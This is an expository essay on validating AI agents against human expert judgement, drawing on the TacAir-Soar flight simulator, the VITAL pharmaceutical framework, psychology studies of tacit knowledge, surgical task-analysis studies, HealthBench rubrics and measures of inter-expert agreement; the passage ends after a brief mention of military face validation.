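# Validating AI agents against human experts, and the limits of testing on cases

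## Using the human expert as the standard

Validating an AI agent against human experts means comparing what the agent does with what skilled people do, or would do, in the same situation. An agent here is a program that observes a situation, chooses actions and carries them out over many steps. It may fly a simulated fighter aircraft, or rank hospitals as possible sites for a drug trial. Plenty of software can be checked without an expert, such as a program that sorts a list alphabetically. But nobody has written down in full how a good fighter pilot flies, so developers who want a program to fly like one have little choice but to compare its flying with that of pilots.

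Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that the agent conforms to its specification, an explicit statement of what it must do that is detailed enough to check. Validation checks that the agent does what its users need, which here means what an expert would do. An agent can pass verification and fail validation, because the specification itself may be wrong. Scott Wallace, a computer scientist at Washington State University Vancouver, built much of his work on that possibility. Model checking, a family of methods for proving that a program obeys stated logical constraints, assumes that any error is in the program and not in the constraints. If the constraints may be wrong too, as Wallace argued in *Behavior Bounding* (2009), developers must test the agent against a "gold standard" of behaviour. This gold standard, or expert standard, is the observed behaviour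 or judgement of human experts.

A test case is one situation in which developers run the agent and a judge assesses what it does. Case-based testing means running the agent on a finite set of test cases. It is unrelated to case-based reasoning, which solves new problems by adapting old solutions. The judge, which software testers call the "oracle", is whatever is used to decide whether the behaviour was right or wrong. It may be an expert watching a screen, a stored record of what experts did, or another program. The conditions of use are the situations the agent will meet after release and how often each one occurs. Test cases may not resemble these conditions.

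### TacAir-Soar and the trouble with good results

TacAir-Soar is a rule-based program that flies virtual military aircraft in training exercises when there aren't enough people to fly them. Researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California began work on it in 1992 and later received funding from DARPA, the American defence research agency. According to *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (1999), it could carry out most of the missions that the American military flies in fixed-wing aircraft.

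Wallace holds that the agent must follow the expert's path through the mission, and that reaching the same end state, such as shooting down the enemy, is not enough. The trainees who fly beside the agent will later go to war in all-human teams, and they learn from how their teammates behave, including when a wingman turns, what he leaves to others, and what he says on the radio. An agent that won its fights by flying in a way no pilot would could teach the trainees to expect things that a human teammate will not do.

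RoadRunner '98, a five-day exercise in July 1998, shows how misleading end states can be. It put American fighter crews into networked simulators. The laboratory in Mesa, Arizona, had only four manned F-16 simulators for its strike packages (groups of aircraft sent together against a target), and TacAir-Soar supplied additional aircraft, flying more than 200 sorties. Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, describe this as the first time the agents had flown as friendly aircraft close to people in simulators.

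During the first two days the agents scored more air-to-air kills than the trainees, so they were excellent pilots by that measure. But they were too busy chasing enemy aircraft to do their own jobs, which was bad for the exercise. When the aircraft that should have knocked out the air defences got drawn into dogfights, ground fire was likely to destroy the bombers that followed, and the enemy airfield could keep sending up fighters.

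This was not necessarily a fault in the agents. They had to abandon their missions when their escorts failed to keep the enemy off them, and an experienced pilot in their position might well have turned to fight too. By the third day trainees and agents were about equal, and by the end of the week the trainees were flying well enough that the agents almost always reached their targets. For the first two days, a judge would have praised the agents on kills alone and failed them on missed targets alone. Neither count could show whether the agents flew as an expert would, because that depends on what each agent was facing and trying to do at the time.

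The record that such a judge needs is a behaviour trace. Wallace defines it as a sequence

B = ((s, G, a)₀, (s, G, a)₁, …, (s, G, a)ₙ)

in which each entry gives, at one sampling point, the state of the environment (s), the goals the actor is pursuing (G) and the action it is performing (a). An observer can record situations and actions by watching. Goals are invisible, so the actor has to supply them: a program writes them to a file as it runs, and a human expert states them aloud during the task or adds them straight afterwards. The extra trouble is worth it because one and the same action can serve different goals. A turn towards an enemy aircraft may be the start of an attack, or the enemy may simply lie on the way to the next waypoint.

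The trace leaves out everything else that went on in the actor's head or code, such as how it weighed the alternatives. This loss is deliberate, since a richer record would be impossible to collect from people. Wallace also assumes that the actor's knowledge stays fixed during the task.

RoadRunner also produced some evidence about how human the agents looked. A pilot who had lost his flight leader joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake and flew with it for some distance before a controller corrected him. Nielsen and colleagues count this towards the government's requirement that computer-generated forces be indistinguishable from humans. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one confused pilot following the image of an aircraft, and the people reporting it included a member of the company that was bringing the system to the Air Force. How expert an agent seems also depends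 a good deal on what its judge can see. Nielsen and colleagues concede that the detailed graphics of the Mesa simulators exposed jerky flight corrections that more casual observers would have missed. The experts evaluating the agents asked for a better view of the inputs to the agents' decisions, so the developers built a display of what each simulated pilot was aware of.

### Where errors enter, and two claims

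Wallace (2005), in *S-Assess*, breaks the making of an agent into four steps:

1. Developers specify which tasks the agent should perform and how it should perform them.
2. They implement the specification as a program.
3. They test the program and refine it, round after round.
4. They release the agent into the environment where it will work.

Errors mostly enter during specification and implementation. Testing exists to remove them, and whatever testing misses goes out with the agent.

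Implementation errors are ordinary programming mistakes. A large agent of this type can take several person-years and many thousands of lines of code, and Wallace thinks it extremely likely that all but the most trivial agents contain mistakes in the early rounds of testing. These are the errors that verification can find, at least in principle, because there is a statement to check the program against.

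Errors in the specification are harder to detect, because checking the program against the specification won't reveal them. Some come from haste, but the more important ones arise because correct behaviour in a complicated task is very hard to state precisely. Developers often write the specification and the program together, interviewing an expert and turning the answers into rules as they go. TacAir-Soar's developers guarded against misunderstandings by linking the program's rules to the doctrine, documents and interviews that supported them. The links let a reviewer check whether a rule matched what the expert had said, but couldn't show what the expert had left out.

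Wallace makes two claims about this process. He supports both with argument and not with data, so they need testing against other evidence.

In the TacAir-Soar project, he writes, "the best specification for expert pilot behavior exists in the minds of expert pilots". No complete written version exists, and experts are not necessarily good at describing the reasoning behind what they do, perhaps more because of how skill works than because of any lack of effort.

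The other concerns case-based testing, which Wallace calls "incomplete by its very nature". To be sure that an agent is free of errors, developers would have to examine every possible situation, and most non-trivial tasks involve an enormous if not infinite number of them. Developers can try to group equivalent situations and test one from each group, but they usually run out of time and money before they finish. Wallace concludes that case-based testing cannot guarantee correct behaviour after release. Developers may still learn a lot from such tests about how often an agent is likely to fail, and how much they can learn is a mathematical question. Wallace's own remedy was to keep checking the agent while it works.

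Testing only works if the people who supervise it can recognise errors, but some of them are the same people who could not say what correct behaviour was. Wallace notices this tension and argues that if supervisors can spot errors, some specification of correct behaviour must exist, even if only in somebody's mind.

An expert's ability to say "that turn was wrong" about one run does not show that he has a complete standard covering runs he has never seen, that he would give the same verdict next month, or that another pilot would agree with him. Wallace himself notes in the later paper that an expert may perform the same task differently on different occasions. It seems safer to say that experts can judge individual cases, and to leave open whether a single specification underlies their judgements.

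### Result, decision, course of action

A judge can compare an agent with the expert on the final result, single decisions, or the whole course of action. These comparisons reveal different errors and take very different amounts of expert time.

Comparing results takes the least effort, and it is enough when only the outcome matters and people can tell a good outcome from a bad one. Wallace accepts this for tasks with clear failure states, and mentions work on CIRCA, a control architecture whose developers tried to keep an automated aircraft out of such states. TacAir-Soar also flies aircraft, but the right comparison depends on an agent's purpose as well as its task. The result may be all that matters if the agent is meant to keep the aircraft from crashing, but not if it is meant to stand in for a squadron mate.

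Individual decisions matter when someone will act on each one, or when a single wrong one can do the damage. The judge then asks whether the agent chose what an expert would have chosen in the same situation. At COYOTE '98, a follow-up demonstration to RoadRunner, a human pilot led a TacAir-Soar wingman by voice. His wording was imprecise and the wingman drifted out of his sight. He ordered it to turn to heading 270. It acknowledged, asked him to authenticate himself, and held its course. Anyone scoring the result would call this a failure, since the leader had lost his wingman. But Nielsen and colleagues explain that theatre procedures required the agent to verify unknown directives, so its decision was by the book. An experienced wingman would have to judge whether following procedure was what an expert would have done at that moment.

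An agent can make a series of defensible decisions and still do the job wrongly. In Wallace's example, engaging a pair of enemy aircraft correctly means destroying the leader and then the wingman. An agent that attacked the wingman first would pursue two appropriate goals in the wrong order, and a judge would notice the mistake only by looking at the sequence. Wallace thinks the sequence of goals and actions is probably the best description of correct behaviour for agents that imitate people, better than any list of permitted or forbidden states.

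The whole course of action is also the hardest thing to compare. Experts vary, so a departure from one recorded run is not necessarily an error, and the judge needs some idea of the range of good runs. Behaviour bounding, the method named in the title of Wallace's later paper, is an attempt to build that range automatically from traces. The comparison also takes a lot of time, because a developer and an expert usually both watch every scenario. The gross errors are gone by the time validation starts, so Wallace expects the pair to spend much of their time watching the agent behave correctly.

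### The same problem in drug development

TacAir-Soar ran on hand-written rules, but the same difficulty arises with agents built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind current chatbots. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for validating such agents in pharmaceutical companies. They work mainly at AstraZeneca, the research-services company IQVIA and the chip maker NVIDIA. They reviewed 113 sources, compared existing regulations and standards, and interviewed 18 specialists.

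Their framework has four layers. A company first states what the agent is for and how risky that use is, then puts basic controls in place (such as limits on which tools the agent may call), validates the agent's behaviour, and documents the evidence. The validation layer uses simulations, adversarial tests and, where available, comparisons with historical data. Where no gold standard exists, it calls for "structured subject-matter expert adjudication", in which people who know the field examine what the agent did and rule on it. Under the framework, automated evaluators may help with volume but should not replace experts where the agent's output influences decisions about a drug's clinical development.

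TacAir-Soar's designers could in principle record a pilot flying the same mission and compare the two runs. Much of trial planning has no such run to copy, so the expert acts as a judge instead. In one of the worked cases, an agent ranks possible sites for a clinical trial. Validators would compare its rankings with the sites the company chose in the past, and would also have clinical-operations staff judge the rankings. The past choices are a convenient standard, but some of them were presumably poor, and an agent that improved on them would lose marks for it.

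Burugupalli and colleagues take much the same two positions as Wallace did two decades earlier. They describe exhaustive testing as generally infeasible, because inputs, tool states and possible execution paths combine into an open-ended space. They also want validators to examine the agent's trajectory, meaning its plans, searches, tool calls and hand-offs, as well as its output. In site selection, one component may read the trial protocol correctly and another may fetch the right enrolment history, but if the hand-off between them omits each site's current capacity, the ranking will look sensible and still be misleading. An agent that monitors enrolment may correctly notice that a trial is behind plan but attribute the delay to the sites, when the cause is that the eligibility criteria are too strict. Burugupalli and colleagues do not expect an agent to repeat itself exactly, since several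 paths may be acceptable.

How much validation an agent needs depends on a risk score. The score is a base value from 1 to 10 for the agent's autonomy, multiplied by factors for how hard its actions are to reverse, how opaque it is and how far it could affect patients. Site ranking scores 5.5 × 1.0 × 1.25 × 1.0 = 6.9, which counts as moderate. An agent that weighs alternative trial designs scores 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4, which counts as very high. The multipliers are meant to be illustrative, and the categories are sensitive to them. With a narrower set of values, three of the four worked cases dropped by one category.

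VITAL is good evidence that practitioners face this problem now, but it acknowledges that it does not yet show that its proposed solution works. Only two of the four worked cases describe agents that exist, both at AstraZeneca, and the interviews record what specialists believe about validation. A prospective evaluation of three to five agents in at least two organisations, lasting 12 to 18 months, is still to come. Its main measures may include the share of prespecified failures that validators detect and how well independent validators agree on an agent's risk tier. The planned measures do not include agreement among the experts who judge the agent's behaviour, although the framework relies on their judgements wherever it has nothing else to compare the agent with.

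## Studies of experts: why they cannot fully state what they do

Wallace had no data for his claim that the best specification of expert flying exists in the minds of expert pilots. Psychologists had been collecting relevant data for decades, although mostly from students, shoppers and surgeons. Their work suggests several reasons why interviewing an expert does not produce a full specification. An expert who has lost conscious access to part of a skill will leave that part out. One who misunderstands his own choices will supply wrong rules, which is arguably worse because the developer has no reason to look for better ones. And some rules have so many exceptions that even an expert with perfect insight into his own mind couldn't list them all.

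### Skill without conscious access

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge of this kind tacit. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). One of his examples, from an earlier book, was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, and the resulting curve pushes him upright. Polanyi worked out that, for a given angle of lean, the cyclist in effect makes the sharpness of the curve inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not help anyone to ride.

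Polanyi argued from examples, while Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed a mechanism in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They assume that people can put into words only what passes through short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items at once. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in his head holds intermediate results there, such as 315 for 7 times 45, and can report them, but someone who adds 3 and 4 retrieves the answer directly and has no steps to report. With enough practice, the steps of longer tasks also stop passing through short-term memory. The person then does the task faster, typically by a factor of ten, and can no longer describe how he does it.

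An experiment by Dean and Martin, cited by Ericsson and Simon, shows this effect of practice on a small scale. People learned lists of paired items. If they already knew from an earlier list that A went with B and B with C, they could use B as a link to learn to pair A with C. A majority reported using at least one such link, but people who kept practising the final list for ten trials after mastering it reported them significantly less often. That was a short period of practice on a dull task, whereas surgeons and pilots practise for years. The people a developer most wants to interview are therefore likely to have the least access to the details of what they do.

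### Plausible reasons that are wrong

People who do not know why they did something will often explain it anyway. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked passers-by in a shop to compare four pairs of nylon stockings and pick the one of best quality. The pairs were identical, but the 52 participants preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly. A similar study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also showed a bias to the right. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after failing to influence the choices through the smell of the garments.

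In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the intended answer, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide. When the experimenters suggested the real cause, about a third agreed that it had probably played a part. This was not good evidence of insight, because for some words nobody reported an influence, and for one word more than twice as many students reported an influence as the researchers estimated had been influenced.

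Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own behaviour with theories about what would plausibly cause it, and that they are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. In one study, they had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* about the accidental drowning of a baby, and removed a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported. Yet 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact, and those who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Both groups seem to have relied on a general idea of what makes a story moving.

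An expert has many such theories from years of training. If a developer asks a pilot why he turned early, the pilot may give the textbook reason whether or not it was his actual reason. The developer may well have read the same textbook, and will probably find the answer convincing.

Nisbett and Wilson studied ordinary people making trivial choices, so their error rates are weak evidence about experts. They also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Critics have since objected to some of the statistics, and a reanalysis of one follow-up study found clear evidence that people did have some access to their mental processes. Experts may sometimes know why they act, but a fluent and confident explanation is not evidence that they do.

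### Thinking aloud instead of explaining afterwards

Ericsson and Simon agree that people often explain themselves badly, but they attribute this to the questions people are asked. A shopper who is asked why she chose a pair of stockings may never have noticed the cause, so she has to infer it. People who instead say whatever is on their minds while they work don't have to infer causes. Ericsson and Simon expect thinking aloud to slow the task slightly without changing how people do it. Asking for reasons is more disruptive, because it makes people think about things they would otherwise have ignored.

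They also point out that a question can easily suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks someone who has just solved a puzzle whether he used a particular subgoal, he could say yes without remembering anything about it. It is much better evidence if he mentions, unprompted and while solving the puzzle, that he is trying to reach the subgoal, and later that he has reached it. For similar reasons, they prefer questions about particular events to questions about general method. They mention a wartime technique in which interviewers asked returning pilots to recall an occasion when they had felt disoriented, and then what they had seen, heard or felt just before.

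The two sides disagree about an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Participants had to grab two hanging cords at the same time, and the solution was to tie a weight to one and swing it like a pendulum. When someone was stuck, Maier would casually set a cord in motion as he walked about the room. The person then typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third of the participants said the hint had helped, even after persistent questioning. Nisbett and Wilson are suspicious even of the reports that credited the hint, because Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

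Ericsson and Simon answer that everyone who described solving the problem in more than one step reported the real hint. On their view, introspection worked for these people, while those who failed to mention the hint had described the solution as coming in a single step and lost the memory of the hint when it did. This is a fair reply about the hint, but it is harder to see how it explains the people who credited the decoy.

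Ericsson and Simon's reply supports relying on experts' accounts of the deliberate part of their work: goals, intermediate results, and options they weigh and reject. That is encouraging for anyone who records behaviour traces, which depend on experts to state their goals. But Ericsson and Simon concede that people thinking aloud tend to leave out acts of recognition, the fine detail of movements, and anything they have practised until it is automatic. People also say less, or stop talking, when the task gets hard. When a cue leads someone straight to the right action, they often don't mention the cue, and researchers have seen this even in chess grandmasters. Most of these problems apply at the same time to a fighter pilot in combat.

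### Running a factory without being able to say how

Shoppers choosing stockings have little skill to describe. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied people who were demonstrably getting better at something. Their best-known task is a simulated sugar factory. The participant sets the number of workers, sees how much sugar comes out, and tries to keep the output at 9,000 tons. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the rule that governs the factory:

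Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁

Here W is the workforce in hundreds and P is the output in thousands of tons, both limited to values from 1 to 12. On two thirds of the turns, a random component moves the output up or down by 1,000 tons. An output of 8,000 or 10,000 tons also counts as a success.

Under this rule, the effect of any workforce depends on the previous output. Leaving the random component aside, 900 workers will hold the output at 9,000 tons if it is already there. If it is at 6,000, the same 900 workers will raise it to 12,000, then return it to 6,000, and it will keep alternating until someone changes the number of workers. A participant who starts from 6,000 would do better to hire 700 or 800. People can develop a feel for this without working out the equation.

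Berry and Broadbent ran three experiments and gave participants a written questionnaire after the task. Practice made people significantly better at controlling the system but no better at answering questions about it. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. People who controlled the system well also tended to give worse answers than people who controlled it badly. Some psychologists took these results as a sign of two separate kinds of learning, one of which produces knowledge that people cannot report.

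Eleven years later, Buchner and colleagues, including Berry, proposed a more mundane explanation of the correlation. The questionnaire asked what would happen from various combinations of output and workforce, of which there are 144. Someone who controls the factory well keeps it near 9,000 tons and sees few of these combinations, while someone who controls it badly sees more of them and so learns more of the answers. They tested this idea on 38 students at the University of Bonn, who had two blocks of 30 turns each, and then in a second experiment. People who controlled the factory better saw fewer different combinations, and people who saw more combinations answered more questions correctly, though only under certain conditions.

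This weakens the case for two opposed kinds of learning. It is less direct evidence against the finding that practice improved control but not answers. It also creates another problem for anyone who interviews experts. A pilot who is good at avoiding trouble may have little experience of getting out of it. If a developer asks him what the agent should do in a situation he has always avoided, he may be guessing, and his answer will look like the others in the interview notes.

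### What surgeons leave out

The most direct measurements come from medical teaching. Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for recovering the steps and decisions behind a skill. Richard Clark, an education researcher at the University of Southern California, worked with surgeons there to measure how much these interviews add to what experts say unaided.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy to junior residents. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards the surgeons described the procedure from memory, and an interviewer then asked them probing questions about it. From these interviews the researchers compiled a checklist of 26 essential steps and a list of decision points, and compared both with what each surgeon had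 said while teaching.

| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained (how to do them) | Decision points described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

All three had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers. The checklist includes steps that a surgeon might well think too obvious to mention, such as checking that the equipment works. But the decision list includes things a beginner could hardly guess, such as how hard one can push the scope without causing harm.

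The percentages are uncertain. The checklists came from interviews with the same three surgeons, so anything that all of them forgot both times is missing from the count, and the true omission rate could be higher. It could also be lower if some items are one surgeon's habits and not part of the procedure. One analyst did the interviews, and nobody checked the coding. The paper also gives two lengths for the decision list, 14 items in the methods and 16 in the abstract and appendix. Surgeon B's score of exactly 25% is possible with 16 items but not with 14, so 16 is probably right.

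A later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), dealt with part of this problem by bringing in other surgeons to help build the list. It covered cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Three experts taught it on video, and three more gave interviews for the "gold standard" list of 46 items. On average, the teachers left out 71% of the items of clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. The figure for decisions is the least reliable because the list contained only five, so 73% represents 11 omissions out of a possible 15 across the three surgeons.

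The teachers covered 44% of the list when they described the operation freely and 66% when interviewers prompted them. So even an interview method designed to recover hidden knowledge missed about a third of the list, which other surgeons had helped to supply.

A broader claim rests on small studies like these. In *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, Yates, Feldon and Clark state that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe how to perform a complex task. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* repeats the figure for medical experts and adds that prompting produced 22% more steps on average. The 22% appears to be the rise from 44% to 66%, which is 22 percentage points, or about 50% more steps. The 70% figure fits the two surgical studies reasonably well, since the colonoscopy surgeons left out between 57%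 and 75% of their decisions. But those studies covered only six surgeons and two procedures, so it would be unwise to assume that the same percentage applies to fighter pilots or to people who plan drug trials.

The surgeons left most of their decisions unreported even though they were thinking aloud. But they were also teaching, so they chose what to say and explained it for a learner, whereas in Ericsson and Simon's method people say whatever comes to mind. The study is better evidence of how experts normally pass on what they know than of what thinking aloud can capture at its best.

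Careful analysis can make explicit some knowledge that seems tacit. LearnLab's *Cognitive task analysis* gives the example of sexing day-old chicks. Biederman and Shiffrar studied which features the experts' task depends on, and brought novices close to expert performance with brief instruction. The task involves a single visual judgement, and the method may work best on such narrow tasks. But the example shows that when experts can't describe what they do, someone else may be able to.

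### Rules with no natural end

The difficulties described so far come from the expert. Another comes from the task, and better interviews would not remove it. Suppose a developer is building an agent to fly light aircraft and asks a pilot when to call the control tower. The pilot gives a sensible rule: *call the tower when you are ten miles from the airfield.* The developer then tests the rule on some cases.

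1. What if approach control, which handles arriving aircraft further out, is already guiding the flight? Then the pilot should not call the tower on his own initiative. He should wait until the approach controller tells him to change frequency.
2. What if the runway is getting close and the controller has still said nothing? Perhaps he is busy and has forgotten. Then the pilot should stop waiting and ask him.
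3. What if the engine starts to fail just as the pilot is about to ask? Then he should get the aircraft under control first and talk when he can.

The third answer needs exceptions too. If another aircraft is on the only runway the pilot can reach, he should speak up at once. The rule has also become vaguer as it has grown longer. It now depends on whether the runway is "close", whether the controller has "forgotten" and whether the pilot is busy, and the agent will need a rule for each of these.

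An experienced pilot would probably answer each question without hesitation. He didn't mention the exceptions at the start because nothing had brought them to mind, and he can't list them all in advance because the list is never complete. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used the term "qualification problem" for the fact that no one can write down all the conditions under which a rule holds in the real world. The authentication rule that the TacAir-Soar wingman followed also had conditions that could not all be written down.

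Rules for human pilots cannot list every exception either, so American flying regulations allow the pilot in command to depart from the rules as far as an emergency requires. This leaves the unlisted cases to the pilot's judgement. That works well for a person who has such judgement, but a developer who copied the clause into an agent would still need a way to handle those cases.

Not every agent needs the full list. The developer only has to cover the conditions in which the agent will be used, which may be much narrower than everything that could happen to an aircraft. An agent that flies only one type of mission in a simulator where engines never fail doesn't need a rule about engine failure. The omission becomes dangerous when someone uses the agent in a wider setting and assumes its rules are complete because they haven't caused trouble so far.

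### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

These problems became a practical obstacle in the 1970s and 1980s, when companies and universities built expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if–then rules taken from specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's pioneers, argued that the difficulty of getting knowledge out of specialists held the field back, and this difficulty became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of concentrated expertise, and they say the work on their own colonoscopy study took about 30 hours.

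According to Wallace, the errors arise partly because neither person in an interview is doing what he is best at. The expert has to describe a task he is good at doing, and the developer, who is good at programming, has to learn enough about flying to turn that description into instructions and know when they apply.

He thinks interviews work well enough for finding out how a task divides into goals and subgoals, but are highly prone to error at a finer level of detail. For example, a pilot can readily say that he attacks the enemy leader before the wingman, but will have more trouble saying exactly what conditions must be met before he breaks off one attack and begins the next.

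Wallace cites earlier work on expert systems for this and gives no error rates. The surgical figures partly support him. In the cricothyrotomy study, the experts mentioned about half of the actions and only about a quarter of the decisions, and all three colonoscopy surgeons named a larger share of the steps than of the decision points. But the cricothyrotomy experts still left out about half of the actions. Experts may report goals and subgoals more completely than individual steps, though neither surgical study measured this. Ericsson and Simon would give a reason to expect it. Experts keep a goal in mind while they work towards it, so they have time to notice it, but they may recognise the moment to act in a fraction of a second and remember only the action.

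For this reason Wallace prefers to build his model of correct behaviour from traces. The expert then has to state only his goals, which is the part experts seem to do best.

### Rubrics as specifications

Developers of agents based on language models seldom write if–then rules, but many ask experts for rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer, with points attached. Each rubric specifies what a good response to one test case must contain and avoid, in enough detail for somebody else to check.

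HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a large example from medicine. It contains 5,000 conversations in which a patient or health worker asks a chatbot for help, and the chatbot under test has to write the next reply. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria for the reply and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. There are 48,562 different criteria in all. GPT-4.1, a language model, grades each reply against the criteria for its conversation. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria the reply meets, divided by the highest possible total.

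Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking whether the patient is breathing normally, and −8 for recommending a drug that could do harm. A reply that recommends the ambulance and the drug but doesn't ask about breathing scores (10 − 8) / 15, or about 13%.

This arrangement avoids some of the trouble with exceptions, because a physician reading one conversation can say what that person should hear now without having to say when chest pain is an emergency in general. But each rubric covers only one conversation, so 5,000 of them do not provide a rule for the next one.

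OpenAI also compared GPT-4.1's marking with physicians' marking on 34 criteria that recur across many conversations and that several physicians had agreed were relevant. For each criterion, GPT-4.1 and the physicians judged whether replies met it. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71 on macro F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect. Physicians also disagreed with each other, and in five of HealthBench's seven conversation themes, GPT-4.1 agreed with them better than the average physician did.

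So a program can apply the physicians' criteria about as consistently as physicians can. Their agreement doesn't show that the criteria are the right ones, because both mark replies only against what is on the list. If a reply contains a dangerous mistake that the physician did not think of when writing the criteria, it loses no points, even when the program and the physicians agree on every item.

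The surgical studies suggest a way to look for such gaps. Researchers could take a finished rubric back to the physician who wrote it, show her a range of good and bad replies, and count how many criteria she adds. They could also ask other physicians to write rubrics for the same conversation without seeing hers. She may well leave out less than the surgeons did, since she can reread the conversation as often as she likes and is not operating on a patient while she writes. But the surgeons also had instructions to be thorough, and they remembered much more once someone questioned them.

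## Measurements of how far experts agree

An expert's verdict is a weak standard if another expert would disagree with it, or if the same expert would change it a month later, because an agent could then pass or fail depending on who judged it and when. Researchers in medicine and the military have measured how much such verdicts vary, and the variation depends heavily on the task.

### Agreement beyond chance

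Suppose two experts watch the same 100 actions by an agent and accept or reject each one. Each accepts 80, and they give the same verdict on 80. Much of this agreement could be due to chance. If two people each accepted 80% of actions at random, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

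κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. The value is low here because the experts often disagreed about which actions to reject. They must both have accepted 70 actions, both rejected 10 and split over the other 20. Each expert rejected 20 actions, and the other agreed with only half of those rejections. A developer who asked each expert for a list of the agent's errors would get two quite different lists.

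Kappa can also be low when experts agree on most cases. If each expert accepts 95 of the 100 actions and they agree on 92, kappa is only 0.16, because with so few rejections, chance alone would produce nearly as much agreement. Figures like these are common for agents nearly ready for release, since developers have already removed their gross errors. It is best to report the counts along with kappa.

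### How much experts vary

Experts agree well when the question is narrow. In *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, three evaluators marked medical students' short answers, and kappa between pairs of evaluators ranged from 0.81 to 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement). Experts agreed much less when rating the quality of exam questions in radiology and related fields. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions* reports intraclass correlations of 0.07 to 0.18, where 1 is also perfect agreement. This may be partly because the questions were all about equally good.

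The evaluators who marked short answers also varied from one marking to another. Their agreement with their own marks was 0.85, 0.90 and 0.98 on weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. The evaluator with the lowest figure agreed more with a colleague (0.91) than with their own marks, though the difference is small and may be due to chance. Marking short answers is an easy case, and a pilot judging whether a wingman turned too early would probably vary more.

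Panels of experts can also disagree with each other. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second panel re-scored 30 cases that earlier panels had scored. Its agreement with the earlier scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.41, depending on what it was scoring and on the measure of agreement. A "jury" of language models agreed more closely with the earlier panels than the second panel did. This doesn't show that the jury was better than the second panel, because the earlier panels may have been wrong.

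### What a match rate can mean

Disagreement among experts changes how we should read an agent's score. Suppose an agent gives the same accept-or-reject verdict as one expert in 80% of cases. If a second expert would also match the first in 80% of cases, the agent is doing as well as a colleague would, and we shouldn't count the other 20% as the agent's errors.

We can go a little further if we assume that both experts are right with the same probability p and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

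p² + (1 − p)² = 0.80, which gives p ≈ 0.89

An agent that never made a mistake would therefore match either expert only about 89% of the time. An agent that matched one of them 95% of the time would have to reproduce some of that expert's mistakes. In practice, experts who learned from the same manual also share mistakes, so their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. An agent that gets those cases right is marked wrong whichever expert it is compared with.

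Some developers of AI benchmarks estimate this ceiling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a benchmark in which language models rate the quality of arguments. A model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the average of the human experts' ratings. Between four and six people independently rated around 50 of the arguments, and from their agreement the benchmark's designers estimate that the best achievable correlation is about 0.85. A model that scores 0.80 is therefore much closer to the maximum than a comparison with 1.0 would suggest. For HealthBench, OpenAI similarly compared GPT-4.1's marking with the agreement among physicians.

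### Officers judging simulated soldiers

According to Simon Goerger's *Validating Human Behavioral Models for Combat Simulations*, the American military most often validates its models of human behaviour by "face validation", in which experts watch a model run and say whether its behaviour looks reasonable. He adds that experts are often chosen partly because they are available, and that organisations do not routinely train them for the job.

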